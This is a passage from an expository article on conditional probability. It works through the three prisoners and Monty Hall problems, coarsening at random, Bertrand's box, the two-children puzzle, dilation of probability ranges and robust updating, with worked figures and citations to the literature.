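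The guard names B in 500 cases, and A goes free in 100 of them, a chance of 1/5. He names C in the other 300, and A goes free in 100 of those, so hearing "C" would have raised A's chance to 1/3. The weighted average is 5/8 × 1/5 + 3/8 × 1/3 = 1/4, which is A's original chance.

When the guard names B, B's chance of going free drops to zero, which raises A's chance. But a fair guard is twice as likely to name B if C is going free as if A is, which shifts probability from A to C. With equal priors, the two effects cancel exactly. Here C starts with twice A's chance and ends with four times A's chance, and the second effect is larger, so A's chance falls.

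Ichikawa and Shimojo (2010), in *Development and implications of the studies concerning the “problem of three prisoners”*, explain that they changed the priors so that different ways of thinking would lead to different answers. In the original puzzle, someone who believes that A learns nothing from the name answers 1/3, which is also correct if the guard is fair. In the new version, the same belief leads to 1/4. Naive conditioning gives (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3, and dividing the chances equally between the two remaining men gives 1/2. Only someone who takes account of the guard's choice gets 1/5, which Ichikawa and Shimojo say is even more counterintuitive than the answer to the original puzzle.

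### When A's chance stays the same

Falk (1990), in *Another Look at the Probabilities of the Notorious Three Prisoners*, examined several simple rules people might use to predict whether evidence will change a probability. She found that none worked in every case and proposed a condition that does.

By Bayes' rule, A's new chance is his old chance multiplied by gA, the probability that the guard gives this answer if A has the pardon, and divided by the overall probability of the answer. If A had some chance to begin with, it stays the same exactly when those two probabilities are equal. It rises if the guard is more likely to give the answer when A has the pardon than he is overall, and falls if he is less likely to.

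Falk's condition compares gA with the average likelihood for the other possibilities, weighted by their priors. This is equivalent to comparing gA with the overall probability, which is a weighted average of gA and that number. With two possibilities, evidence raises the probability of whichever one makes the evidence more likely. With three, gA has to be compared with the weighted average for B and C, and comparing it with C's likelihood alone can mislead. The standard guard is twice as likely to say "B" if C has the pardon as if A has it, but A's chance doesn't fall, because the guard could not have said "B" if B had the pardon.

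For a truthful guard who always answers and never names A, the likelihood of "B" is 0 if B has the pardon and 1 if C has it. With priors pB and pC, their weighted average is

pC / (pB + pC).

A's chance stays the same if gA equals this number.

| Priors for A, B and C | gA | Average for B and C | A's chance after "B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | still 1/3 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | still 1/2 |
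| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | down to 1/5 |
| 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 | up to 1/3 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | still 1/4 |

If the guard is fair, A's prior chance of a pardon doesn't affect whether that chance rises or falls. His chance stays the same if B and C were equally likely to be pardoned, falls if the guard names the less likely of the two, and rises if the guard names the more likely one.

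園 and 葛西 give examples of how this might happen. Suppose A and B committed similar crimes, of a kind the authorities have never treated leniently, while C's crime was different. C is then much more likely than B to go free, and if a fair guard names B, A should feel worse. If instead A and C committed the similar crimes and the authorities are usually strict about them, B is the most likely to go free, so hearing that B will die is good news for A.

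In the last row of the table, the guard's bias offsets the unequal priors. Pickering and Xu's jailer has orders not to tell any prisoner his own fate, which he obeys as long as he never names the man who asks. An order to give A no evidence about his fate would be harder to follow. The guard would have to know the priors A uses and, if A had the pardon, name B with probability pC / (pB + pC). He could flip a coin if B and C were equally likely to be pardoned. With Shimojo and Ichikawa's priors, he could roll a die and name B on four of its six faces.

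### The guard and the host

The standard guard's answers have the same likelihoods as the standard host's choices of door. The guard may not name A or the pardoned man, just as the host may not open door 1 or show the car. C's 2/3 chance of being pardoned equals the contestant's chance of winning if she switches. But the two stories leave different assumptions unstated.

A contestant needs less information than A because she only has to decide whether to switch, and the host's preference between doors doesn't affect that decision if he otherwise follows the standard rules. A wants to know his actual chance, which changes with gA. The contestant can also protect herself against the crew favouring one door by picking her first door at random, but A can't choose which prisoner he is, so he can't protect himself in this way against a governor who favours C.

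Unlike the contestant, who sees the goat, A has to take the guard's word. Loschi and colleagues consider a prisoner who hears the news unexpectedly and isn't sure it is true. They assume he still thinks that he and C are equally likely to live if B dies. His chance of living is then half the probability he gives to B's death. If he is 90% sure that B will die, his chance is 45%. If he is only two-thirds sure, as he was before the guard spoke, it stays at 1/3.

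Most versions also leave out whether the guard could have refused to answer. Gardner's warden thinks overnight before he agrees, and Lindley's jailer answers because he accepts Alan's argument that the name is harmless. That argument applies equally whoever has the pardon, so it gives the guard no reason to refuse more often in one case than in another. The Monty Hall host may have such a reason, because he could lose a car. A guard might still find it harder to talk to a prisoner he knows is about to die, and so refuse him more often.

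The calculation is the same as for a host who may decline to open a door. If the guard answers with probability s when A has the pardon and with probability r when A is condemned, A's chance after hearing "B" is

s / (s + 2r).

This is still 1/3 if r and s are equal. A guard who always answers a pardoned man but answers a condemned one only half the time has s = 1 and r = 1/2. A's chance of a pardon is then 1/2 whether he hears "B" or "C". The argument from the imagined guard no longer rules this out, because A could not be sure of hearing a name at all. If this guard had refused to answer, A would have known he was condemned.

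## When the reported fact is enough by itself

Naive conditioning gives the wrong answer for the standard host and the standard guard, but the right one for the falling host, for a guard who answers the question "Will B be executed?", and for a lazy host who opens the door he prefers. Grünwald and Halpern worked out in general when it can be trusted. This matters in practice because naive conditioning takes much less computation. A computer that tracks which of 100 people have a disease must already handle 2 to the power of 100 possible combinations. To account for how its information was obtained, it would also have to consider every report it might have received in each combination.

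### The full space

The full space contains every pair of a true state and an observation possible in that state. Grünwald and Halpern call it the "sophisticated" space, in contrast to the naive space, which lists only the states. If the guard always answers prisoner A, tells the truth and never names A, the full space has four pairs.

| Who has the pardon | What the guard says | Probability |
|---|---|---|
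| A | "B will be executed" | gA / 3 |
| A | "C will be executed" | (1 − gA) / 3 |
| B | "C will be executed" | 1/3 |
| C | "B will be executed" | 1/3 |

The governor's draw gives each man a one-third chance of a pardon. It doesn't determine how A's third is split between the first two rows, because that depends on how the guard chooses which of them to name when B and C will both die.

When A hears the guard name B, he should keep the two pairs in which the guard does so and rescale their probabilities, which gives him the usual chance of surviving, gA / (1 + gA). Naive conditioning keeps a third pair, the one in the second row, because B dies there too, even though the guard names C in that row and A heard him name B.

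### Coarsening at random

The report "B will be executed" is coarser than the whole truth, since it narrows the pardon down to A or C without settling which. Naive conditioning is correct after a report exactly when that report is equally likely in every state compatible with it, leaving aside states that had no chance to begin with. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random, or CAR. Grünwald and Halpern credit it to a 1991 paper by Heitjan and Rubin, and they take their formal statement of it from a 1997 paper by Gill, van der Laan and Robins. (This is the same Gill who later wrote about Monty Hall.)

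Naive conditioning is correct exactly when the report is equally likely in every state compatible with it. This follows from Bayes' rule. If the likelihood is the same in all those states, it cancels and leaves the priors to be rescaled, which is all that naive conditioning does. If it differs between two states, the odds between them should change, but naive conditioning leaves them unchanged. For a host who opens door 3, the condition is h1 = h2, meaning that he is as likely to open that door when the car is behind door 1 as when it is behind door 2.

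Statisticians mostly use the condition for incomplete data. Grünwald and Halpern describe a drug trial in which some patients drop out before anyone can measure the drug's effect on their blood pressure. Suppose the drug works for 100 of 200 patients. If 20 of those 100 drop out, along with 20 of the others, the drug works for 80 of the remaining 160, which is still half. If instead 10 patients for whom it works and 50 for whom it fails drop out, it works for 90 of the remaining 140, or 64%. An analyst who takes the success rate from the patients who stayed is assuming that patients were equally likely to drop out whether or not the drug worked for them.

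### No guard can satisfy the condition for both names

Grünwald and Halpern prove that if a truthful guard always names either B or C, naive conditioning gives the wrong probabilities after at least one of the two names, whatever his preference between them.

If C has the pardon, this guard always names B. Naive conditioning is therefore right after "B" only if he also always names B when A has the pardon, so gA = 1. But then he says "C" only when B has the pardon, so A has no chance after hearing it, while naive conditioning gives him 1/2. If the guard instead always names C when A has the pardon, so gA = 0, naive conditioning is right after "C" and wrong after "B". If gA is strictly between 0 and 1, naive conditioning is wrong after both names.

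The same argument applies to any procedure with two possible reports. Naive conditioning can give the right probabilities after either report only if the states compatible with both reports have total probability 0 or 1. In the prisoners' puzzle, the only state compatible with both reports is a pardon for A, which has probability 1/3.

A record of the guard's answers would not reveal the problem. Gill, van der Laan and Robins proved that the reports alone can never rule out coarsening at random. Suppose a long record shows that the guard named B and C equally often. Naive conditioning would fit that record if A never got the pardon, because the guard would then name B only when C had it. To rule this out, we also need some information about who was pardoned.

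### Reports that do not overlap

The procedure does not matter if no state is compatible with more than one possible report. Grünwald and Halpern prove that only in this case is naive conditioning right under every procedure.

If each state allows only one truthful report, counting silence as a report, that report is certain in every state compatible with it, so naive conditioning is correct. If a state allows two different reports, at least one of them is also compatible with a state that the other excludes. A procedure could give that report in the second state but never in the first, and naive conditioning would then be wrong.

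A guard who must truthfully answer the question "Will B be executed?" has no choice about what to say. He says "no" if B is pardoned and "yes" if A or C is. The standard Monty Hall host sometimes does have a choice. If the player has picked door 1, the host must open door 3 when the car is behind door 2, and door 2 when the car is behind door 3, but he can open either one when the car is behind door 1.

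### Choosing the question without knowing the answer

The falling host's possible reports overlap too. If the car is behind door 1, he might reveal a goat behind door 2 or door 3. Naive conditioning still works in his case because which door his fall opens doesn't depend on where the car is, and the open door reveals what is behind it.

In Grünwald and Halpern's model, one of several sensors is chosen at random, independently of the true state, and reports which of its non-overlapping readings is true. They show that the reported fact is then always enough to give the right probabilities. Mueser and Granberg's traveller, who draws one of three papers at random, is another example. The standard host, by contrast, checks where the car is before he chooses a door.

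| Case | States compatible with each possible report | Naive conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Guard answers "Will B be executed?" | Yes: A or C. No: B | Right after both answers |
| Falling host | Goat at 3: doors 1 or 2. Goat at 2: doors 1 or 3. Car at 3: door 3. Car at 2: door 2 | Right after every report |
| Standard host | Goat at 3: doors 1 or 2. Goat at 2: doors 1 or 3 | Wrong after both reports |
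| Lazy host who prefers door 3 | Goat at 3: doors 1 or 2. Goat at 2: doors 1 or 3 | Right after door 3, wrong after door 2 |

Naive conditioning can be right even when the question isn't chosen independently. For example, it is right if the guard names one of the two condemned men at random, including A if A is condemned. This guard can't be choosing a man at random and reporting that man's fate, because he would then sometimes have to announce a pardon.

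Grünwald and Halpern allow the procedure to discard an answer and start again. For example, the guard could draw one of the three names from a hat, announce it if that man will die, and draw again if that man has the pardon. Each draw has a one-in-three chance of being discarded, no matter who has the pardon. Grünwald and Halpern prove that a procedure satisfies the condition for all its reports if and only if it is equivalent to one of this kind, in which the chance of discarding an answer is the same in every state.

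The standard guard could also draw names from a hat, but the hat would contain only B and C. If A has the pardon, the guard never has to discard a draw, but if B or C has it, he discards half of them. Because of this imbalance, the fact he reports is not enough by itself. The host who tries a door at random and sometimes finds it locked has the same imbalance.

### Boxes, cards and children

Joseph Bertrand published a puzzle with the same four pairs in 1889. One box holds two gold coins, another holds two silver coins, and a third holds one of each. Someone picks a box at random, takes out one of its coins at random, and finds that the coin is gold. How likely is the other coin in that box to be gold?

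Drawing a gold coin rules out the silver box. The probability that the coin came from the gold box is 2/3, because a gold coin was certain to come out of that box and had only an even chance of coming out of the mixed box. The mixed box corresponds to A, since it is the only state that allows either report. If someone had instead looked at both coins and answered yes to the question "Is there a gold coin in the box?", the probability would have been 1/2.

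In *Conditional Probabilities*, Falk uses a version with three cards: one blue on both sides, one green on both sides, and one with a side of each colour. A card drawn at random lands with a blue side up. Most people reason from the fact that it is not the all-green card. Falk replies that this is only an inference from what they saw, and that they should condition on the blue side itself. The three blue sides are equally likely to be showing, and two of them have blue on the back.

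Falk also met the problem in real life. A woman was expecting twins, and Falk takes two boys, two girls and one of each to be equally likely. A test on cells from one randomly chosen fetus showed a boy. The chance of two boys was then 2/3, because the test was twice as likely to show a boy if there were two boys as if there was one of each.

The two-children puzzle is more contentious. Mr Smith has two children, and at least one is a boy. How likely is it that both are? If boys and girls are equally common and the sexes of the two children are independent, the prior probabilities are 1/4 for two boys, 1/2 for one of each, and 1/4 for two girls. Naive conditioning rules out two girls and gives 1/3. This is correct if somebody asked Mr Smith whether he had at least one boy. But if we meet him out walking with a child he picked at random, and the child is a boy, the answer is 1/2, because he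 was certain to be with a boy if he has two but had only an even chance if he has one.

Bar-Hillel and Falk (1982), in *Some teasers concerning conditional probabilities*, conclude that, in general, it is important to determine how the information was obtained. They say the probability space for such a problem should be able to represent both the outcome and the statistical experiment that produced it, as the full space does.

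Hutchison (1999), in *What Are Conditional Probabilities Conditional Upon?*, restates the puzzle about the children using coins. An urn contains two coins with two heads, two with two tails and four ordinary ones. Eve draws a coin at random, takes it behind a screen and comes back with one face showing. Adam knows how she decides which face to show, and he sees a head. His probability that the coin has two heads depends on how she decides.

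| How Eve decides | Chance of showing a head if the coin has two | Chance if it has one | Adam's probability of two heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a tail whenever she can | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tosses the coin fairly and shows the upper face | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shows a head whenever she can | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Shows a head only if the coin also has a tail | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only the third procedure agrees with naive conditioning. Hutchison calls such a procedure "persistent", because it always reports the fact when it is true. But a procedure doesn't have to be persistent to agree with naive conditioning. If Eve showed a head half the time in both cases and otherwise stayed behind her screen, Adam's answer would still be 1/3.

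Hutchison also shows how someone could lose money without being lied to. A woman picks a two-child family at random and tosses a coin. On tails, she does nothing. On heads, she looks at the family and turns on a green light if it has exactly one boy. If it has two boys, she tosses again and turns on the light only if she gets another head. Out of 1,600 families, the light comes on for about 400 with one boy and 100 with two. A gambler pays her $1 each time it comes on and receives $4 if there are two boys. He knows only that a green light means at least one boy, so he puts the chance of two boys at 1/3 and expects to profit. But he pays about $500 and gets back about $400.

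Surveys don't settle which answer is right for Mr Smith. Vos Savant asked readers with two children, at least one of them a boy, to write in, and 35.9% of the 17,946 who replied had two boys. That is close to 1/3, but Neufeld and Finnestad point out that such surveys build in the procedure that gives 1/3. Vos Savant had asked every family with a boy to reply, much as the classroom trials of Monty Hall had used the standard host.

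Neufeld and Finnestad also discuss a variant in which at least one child is a boy born on a Tuesday. There are 196 equally likely combinations of sex and weekday for two children. Of these, 27 include a Tuesday boy, and 13 of the 27 have two boys. A parent who answers yes when asked whether they have a Tuesday boy therefore has two boys with probability 13/27. The same is true of every other day. It does not follow that the probability is 13/27 for any family with a boy, even though every boy was born on some day. That inference repeats the mistake of the prisoner who imagined the guard's answer. The cases overlap, because a family with one son born on a Tuesday and another on a Wednesday belongs to both days.

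### What one should condition on

We get the right probabilities in all these puzzles if we condition on the report instead of the fact reported. Philosophers and statisticians disagree about whether this changes the rule of conditioning or just applies it properly.

Hutchison thinks the rule needs amending. Under the usual rule, someone who learns only that Y is true should adopt the probabilities conditional on Y. He would have her adopt the probabilities conditional on her having found out that Y is true. The obvious objection is that a careful user of the rule already does this, because she should condition on all her evidence, and anyone who learns that a coin has a head also learns something about how she found out.

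Hutchison designed the game with the screen to meet this objection. Adam knows Eve's procedure before she draws the coin. Hutchison argues that when Adam sees the head, the only relevant thing he learns is that the coin has one, yet the usual rule still gives the wrong answer for most procedures. I don't think he succeeds. Adam knew how Eve would choose, but he didn't know which face she would show until he saw the head. That she showed a head is more specific than the fact that the coin has one. For example, if she shows tails whenever she can, she would never show him the head of an ordinary coin.

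Hutchison has a better case when he complains about how people use the rule. Some philosophers of science, including Howson and Urbach, argue that evidence always supports a hypothesis that logically implies it. Hutchison's counterexample is an office with two secretaries. During a flu epidemic he is 20% confident that both are away. He arrives to find a note saying that one of them is away. The hypothesis that both are away implies that at least one is, and that fact does support it, but finding the note sharply lowers his confidence in the hypothesis, because the other secretary most likely wrote it.

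Even a false message can be good evidence if the listener conditions on having received it. Suppose Eve announces that 2 plus 2 is 5 if and only if the coin has two heads. When Adam hears her say it, he can be certain that the coin has two heads.

The two sides would calculate the same probabilities for Adam. Hutchison expected many readers to reply that his rule is what the usual rule had always meant. He ultimately writes his rule as an ordinary conditional probability for a two-stage process, the draw and the signal.

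Bovens and Ferreira (2010), in *Monty Hall drives a wedge between Judy Benjamin and the Sleeping Beauty*, hold that the rule is sound but people misapply it. They call conditioning on the bare fact a "standard error in implementing Bayesian updating". They were referring to Bovens's own argument in *Judy Benjamin is a Sleeping Beauty* (2010), about a soldier, Judy, who is equally likely to be in any quarter of a region. Two quarters are Red and two are Blue, and each colour has a headquarters area and a second company area. A reliable source tells her that if she is in Red territory, she is in its headquarters area. This excludes the Red second company area, and Bovens concluded that her probability of being in Red should fall from 1/2 to 1/3.

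This is right if she asked whether she was in the Red second company area and the source said no. But suppose the source always completes the sentence "If you are in Red territory, you are in...", truthfully if she is in Red and by tossing a coin if she is in Blue. The message she heard then has probability 1 if she is in the Red headquarters area and 1/2 if she is in either Blue quarter. Her probability of being in Red stays at 1/2, just as A's chance stays at 1/3 with the standard guard.

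### Listing what one might have been told

The statistician Glenn Shafer argued in 1985 that conditioning on a fact is legitimate only if a procedure had already specified that fact as something a person might learn. Neufeld and Finnestad retell his example of a pack containing only the aces and twos of hearts and spades. A player receives two cards, and the dealer asks whether she has an ace. She says yes, which makes the probability that she has both aces 1/5. Then she adds that she has the ace of hearts.

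If she would always name one of her aces, tossing a coin to choose when she had both, the probability that she has both is still 1/5. If she would name the ace of hearts whenever she had it, the probability rises to 1/3. If she would volunteer a suit only when she had both aces, it is 1. The dealer asked a simple question and had no reason to plan for an added remark or a smile.

The usual advice is to condition on everything one has learned, including the fact of having learned it. Shafer (2021), in *Comment*, says this already assumes a procedure, because the possibilities must specify what a person will learn at every point. He finds it "deceptive" to leave that assumption unstated, because stating it makes it obvious that people often cannot supply a probability model for their entire learning process.

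Grünwald and Halpern concede that the need for a full space, and the form it must take, may become clear only after the message arrives. Before she contacted headquarters, Judy could hardly have listed everything it might say.

In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, Shafer had been somewhat more lenient. He accepted that an argument from conditioning can be persuasive without a stated procedure, as long as nothing has systematically biased the choice of information. The guard's report does not meet this condition, because whatever he says leaves A among the remaining possibilities. Shafer wanted to define the absence of bias more precisely, but the only way he could see was to specify a random mechanism, which, as he pointed out, brings back the missing procedure. His example was to pick a set of non-overlapping answers at random and report the true one, which is the mechanism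 with sensors that Grünwald and Halpern later analysed.

One response to problems that don't specify a procedure is to refuse to solve them. Nathan took roughly this position in 1986, objecting that Bar-Hillel and Falk had applied mathematics to puzzles too ambiguous for it. Bar-Hillel (1989) replied in *Discussion* that real-life problems seldom come in a form that guarantees a unique solution, so people need a way to deal with ambiguous ones.

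The calculation also doesn't require a complete list of the remarks the guard might have made. A needs only the ratio of gA to gC, and he can judge that without such a list. But he does have to consider the alternatives that affect the ratio. If it never occurs to him that the guard could have said "C", he will set gA to 1 and get 1/2.

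## When the host's or guard's procedure is unknown

A contestant may have to choose without knowing the host's rules. She has picked door 1, door 3 is open with a goat behind it, and she doesn't know h1 or h2. She can't avoid choosing, because doing nothing means keeping door 1. She could assign probabilities to the procedures the host might be following, work out the range of answers those procedures allow, or look for an answer that does tolerably well under any of them.

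### Weighing the possible hosts

Suppose she gives a probability of 1/2 to the standard host, 3/10 to an ignorant host who opens door 2 or door 3 at random, and 1/5 to the hostile host, who opens a door only when her first pick is right. The table shows how often she would see a goat behind door 3 in 600 games with this mixture of hosts.

| Host | Games | Goat at door 3, car behind door 1 | Goat at door 3, car behind door 2 |
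|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 300 | 50 | 100 |
| Ignorant | 180 | 30 | 30 |
| Hostile | 120 | 20 | 0 |
| All | 600 | 100 | 130 |

Switching wins 130 of these 230 games, a probability of 13/23, or about 57%.

Seeing the goat should also change her view of which host she faces. The standard host shows a goat behind door 3 in half of his games, the ignorant host in a third and the hostile host in a sixth. The standard host runs 150 of the 230 games in which she sees that goat, so his probability rises from 1/2 to 15/23. The ignorant host's falls from 3/10 to 6/23, and the hostile host's from 1/5 to 2/23.

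If she forgot to revise these weights, she would make the wrong choice. Switching wins with probability 2/3 against the standard host, 1/2 against the ignorant host and 0 against the hostile one. Averaging these probabilities with her original weights gives 29/60, or about 48%, so she would stay.

A quicker method is to average h1 and h2 over the hosts with the original weights and put the results into the usual formula. All three hosts have h1 = 1/2. The average of h2 is 1/2 × 1 + 3/10 × 1/2 + 1/5 × 0 = 13/20, and 13/20 divided by 1/2 + 13/20 is again 13/23. Switching is better exactly when the standard host has more weight than the hostile one. Giving the ignorant host more weight moves the answer towards 1/2 but never past it.

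Manfredotti and Viappiani (2021), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Monty Hall Problem with Epistemic Uncertainty*, add the helpful host, who opens a door only when the first pick is wrong. Switching is then better if the standard host's weight plus twice the helpful host's is greater than the hostile host's. They suggest that a contestant with no information could give all four hosts equal weight, in which case she should switch.

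The contestant's exact chance of winning by switching depends on details she can't check. Their random host picks any of the three doors and does nothing if he lands on the car or the contestant's door. With him as one of the four equally weighted hosts, switching wins with probability 7/11. If we replace him with the ignorant host from the table, the probability is 5/8. If we drop the helpful host and weight the other three equally, it is exactly 1/2. Equal weights therefore don't represent a complete lack of information, because the result still depends on which hosts someone chose to list.

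Watching earlier games is a better source of weights. Manfredotti and Viappiani estimate how often the host offers a switch with Laplace's rule, which adds one to the number of offers and two to the number of games before dividing. Suppose a contestant has seen six games. Both players who picked the car got an offer, but only one of the four who picked a goat did. She estimates the probability of an offer as 3/4 for a player who picked the car and 2/6, or 1/3, for a player who picked a goat. Switching then wins with probability 8/17, slightly less than half, so she should stay.

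The blog post *Learning the Monty Hall problem* argues that a few games would usually settle the matter. Suppose the host always opens another door, but the contestant doesn't know how likely he is to expose the car when her first pick is wrong. If she treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, switching and staying are equally good after she sees a goat. If she has watched one earlier game in which the player picked a goat and the host avoided the car, switching wins with probability 4/7.

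The post also considers a very suspicious contestant, who starts by expecting the host to make the offer to 10 in 11 players who are right and only 1 in 11 who are wrong. If he is really the standard host, the post estimates that seven games would usually be enough to change her mind. Updating her two averages game by game gives about twelve, which is still few. But this assumes that the host will treat her as he treated the others. A host who wanted to keep an especially valuable car could play by the standard rules for weeks and then turn hostile.

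### Averaging over the host's preference

Morgan and colleagues made a subtler version of the weighting mistake in their 1991 article. If a host has a known preference q for door 3 and opens it, switching wins with probability 1/(1 + q). For an unknown q, they treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible and averaged this expression, which gives the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.693, instead of the correct 2/3.

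Hogbin and Nijdam's *Letter to the Editor* (2010) corrected the error in the journal that had published it. Hogbin writes that Morgan and colleagues thanked the two letter writers for the correction, and Gill confirms that Morgan and colleagues acknowledged the mistake.

The reason is easier to see with only two possible hosts. One always opens door 2 when he has a choice (q = 0), the other always opens door 3 (q = 1), and each runs 300 games. The first host opens door 3 in 100 of his games, and switching wins all of them. The second opens it in 200, and switching wins 100. Switching therefore wins 200 of the 300 games in which door 3 opens, or 2/3. A plain average of the two hosts' win rates, 1 and 1/2, gives 3/4, which is too high because a contestant who sees door 3 open is more likely to be facing the second host.

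The same correction works when q can take any value. A host with preference q opens door 3 in a share (1 + q)/3 of his games, so once the contestant sees it open, she should weight each value of q in proportion to 1 + q. This cancels the 1 + q in the denominator of the formula, and the average is 2/3. It is quicker to average q itself, which gives 1/2, so h1 = 1/2, h2 = 1, and switching wins with probability 2/3. As Hogbin points out, the answer is 2/3 for any distribution of belief about q that averages 1/2.

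A simple symmetry check would have exposed the error. The calculation that gave 0.693 after door 3 would also give 0.693 after door 2, so always switching would win 69.3% of all games. In fact it wins exactly two thirds, whatever the host's preference. Hogbin also notes that Morgan and colleagues ignored which door the host opened, although they had criticised other solutions for doing the same.

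In a single game, not knowing the host's preference is equivalent to knowing that he tosses a coin, but this isn't true over several games. After the contestant sees door 3 open once, her average for q rises from 1/2 to 5/9. Suppose she doesn't find out where the car was and plays the same host again, starting with door 1. If he opens door 3 again, switching wins with probability 9/14, or about 64%. If he opens door 2, switching wins with probability 9/13, or about 69%. With a host who is known to toss a coin, both probabilities would stay at 2/3.

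Similarly, a prisoner who thinks every preference the guard might have is equally likely should put his own chance at 1/3 after hearing B's name, but he should also now suspect that the guard leans towards naming B.

Gill objects to assuming a uniform distribution just because a problem doesn't supply one. He blames this kind of habit for the wrongful conviction of the Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk and for the doping case against the German skater Claudia Pechstein. The habit does less harm here, because switching is never worse than staying, whatever the value of q. It can do real harm when the contestant doesn't know whether the host had to open a door, because whether she should switch then depends on the distribution she assumes.

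### Reporting a range

Someone with no basis for weighting the possible procedures can instead report every answer those procedures would give. If a truthful guard must name B or C and says "B", A's chance is between 0 and 1/2. If the host must show a goat and opens door 3, switching wins with a probability between 1/2 and 1. If he may decline to open a door, that probability can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

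The contestant can decide to switch if her probability of winning by switching is known to lie between 1/2 and 1, since staying is never better. A range from 0 to 1 doesn't help her choose.

Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, trace the range for the prisoner to a 1978 book review by Diaconis and describe it as the most accepted solution in the literature. On this solution, A's chance is exactly 1/3 before the guard speaks and somewhere from 0 to 1/2 after he names either B or C. Oddly, A knows in advance that either answer will leave him less certain of his chance.

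Statisticians call this dilation. It happens when every possible observation would widen the range of probabilities, with the new range containing the old one. Gong and Meng credit I. J. Good with discovering it in 1974, and Seidenfeld and Wasserman with the first detailed study in 1993.

Gong and Meng also give a medical example in which dilation seems natural. In a clinical trial, a fair draw decides which of two patients, Oreta and Tang, gets treatment I and which gets treatment II. Nobody knows anything else that distinguishes them, so the chance that Oreta improves more than Tang is 1/2. Nobody knows which treatment is better either, so after news that Tang got treatment I, the chance could be anything from 0 to 1.

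They didn't lose any knowledge by hearing the result of the draw. They had never known which treatment was better, but before the draw this made no difference to Oreta's chances. Similarly, A never knew which name the guard preferred, but this didn't affect A's chance of a pardon until he heard a name.

The two ranges for A are also less independent than they look. Suppose x is his chance after hearing "B" and y his chance after hearing "C". Gong and Meng show that for any one guard,

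y = (1 − 2x) / (2 − 3x).

If x is 1/2, y must be 0, and if x is 0, y must be 1/2. Two formal rules for updating ranges are inconsistent with this. Dempster's rule, which Pearl criticized, gives 1/2 after either name, and the geometric rule gives 0 after either name. Each rule in effect assumes that the guard follows one procedure if A hears "B" and a different one if A hears "C".

How much dilation matters depends on what the range is for. If the range is supposed to describe what someone knows, dilation is a serious drawback, as Gong and Meng point out, because observations ought to make the range narrower. Dilation is less of a problem if the ends of the range are prices. Suppose a ticket pays $60 if A has the pardon. Before the guard speaks, A would buy it for less than $20 or sell it for more than $20. Afterwards he will buy it only if it is free and sell it only for $30 or more. He doesn't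 trade at prices in between, and nobody can get him to accept a set of trades that is certain to lose money.

He can still miss a good bet. If someone offers him the ticket for $15 before the guard speaks, he should take it, because it is worth $20 on average. After he hears either name, the ticket might be worth nothing, so a prisoner who goes by the bottom of the range refuses. He would do better to block his ears, or to decide beforehand to buy the ticket whichever name he hears, which gains him $5 on average whatever procedure the guard uses.

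Ranges can also prevent people from learning. Suppose a contestant knows that the host is either the standard host or the ignorant one, and has seen him show a goat in all twenty games so far. The ignorant host would do this in about one of every 3,300 runs of twenty games. If she had started by giving the two hosts equal weights, she would now be almost sure that he is the standard host. But if she had allowed the ignorant host any weight from 0 to 1, she would still have to allow that whole range, because a weight of 1 stays at 1 however unlikely the results. Gong and Meng prove a general version of this result. To learn from the earlier games, she has to rule out the most extreme weights beforehand.

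### Preparing for the worst host

van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Probability Updating*, look for a single answer that is safe against every procedure. They treat the problem as a game. The host, whom they call the quizmaster, chooses a procedure. The contestant sees what he reveals and announces a probability for each door. She then pays a penalty, which is larger the further her probabilities were from the truth. She tries to keep the average penalty low, and the imagined host tries to make it high.

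The Brier score, a common penalty, adds up the squared errors for all the doors. If she announces 1/3 for door 1 and 2/3 for the other closed door, her penalty is 8/9 when the car is behind door 1 and 2/9 when it isn't. Her average penalty is 1/3 × 8/9 + 2/3 × 2/9 = 4/9, whichever door the host prefers. The table compares this plan with two others when the host must show a goat.

| Probability she gives door 1 | Host prefers door 3 | Host tosses a coin | Host prefers door 2 |
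|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 after either door opens | 4/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| 1/2 after either door opens | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 after door 3 opens, 0 after door 2 opens | 1/3 | 7/12 | 5/6 |

The last plan is best against a host who always opens door 3 when he can, but it does very badly if he has the opposite preference. A host who tosses a coin is the hardest to predict, and no plan has an average penalty below 4/9 against him. So the safest plan is to announce 1/3 and 2/3, the same probabilities as for the standard host. Van Ommen and colleagues get this answer for both the Brier score and a logarithmic penalty.

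They give another example with a fair die. Someone sees the result and may report only that it is from 1 to 4 or that it is from 3 to 6. He reports 1 to 4. Naive conditioning gives each of these four numbers a probability of 1/4. The safest answer under the logarithmic penalty is 1/3 each for 1 and 2, and 1/6 each for 3 and 4. Like the contestant's own door, 3 and 4 are compatible with both reports.

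In both examples, a possibility compatible with more than one report gets the same probability after each. Van Ommen and colleagues call this condition "reverse coarsening at random" because it swaps the roles of states and reports in the ordinary condition. They show that it identifies the best plan in a wide class of games, including many in which the exact form of the penalty makes no difference. The condition doesn't cover every case, and they found games very similar to Monty Hall in which the two penalties lead to different answers.

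Van Ommen and colleagues agree that few people who pass on information are trying to be as unhelpful as possible. Newspaper publishers want to sell copies, for example, and some information comes from a process with no aims. They still recommend the method to someone who doesn't want to make assumptions about the source, because it limits her expected penalty. However, she could get a lower expected penalty if she knew something about the host and used it.

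The method still requires a list of what the host is allowed to do, and it no longer gives 1/3 if he can also leave every door shut. The least helpful host then never opens a door, and the contestant's best response is to give each door 1/3, for a penalty of 2/3. If he does open door 3, she can keep her average penalty within this limit by giving door 1 any probability between about 0.42 and 0.58. This range includes the popular answer of 1/2 but excludes 1/3, with which a hostile host could push her average penalty above 2/3 by opening a door only when the car is behind door 1.

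### Whether the puzzle has an answer

Nathan's *How Not to Solve It* (1986) examined six well-known probability puzzles. He wanted to separate turning a puzzle into mathematics from solving it. He argued that trying to list all the possible outcomes removes the paradox, because each puzzle then turns out to be either ambiguous, and so without a solution, or quite straightforward.

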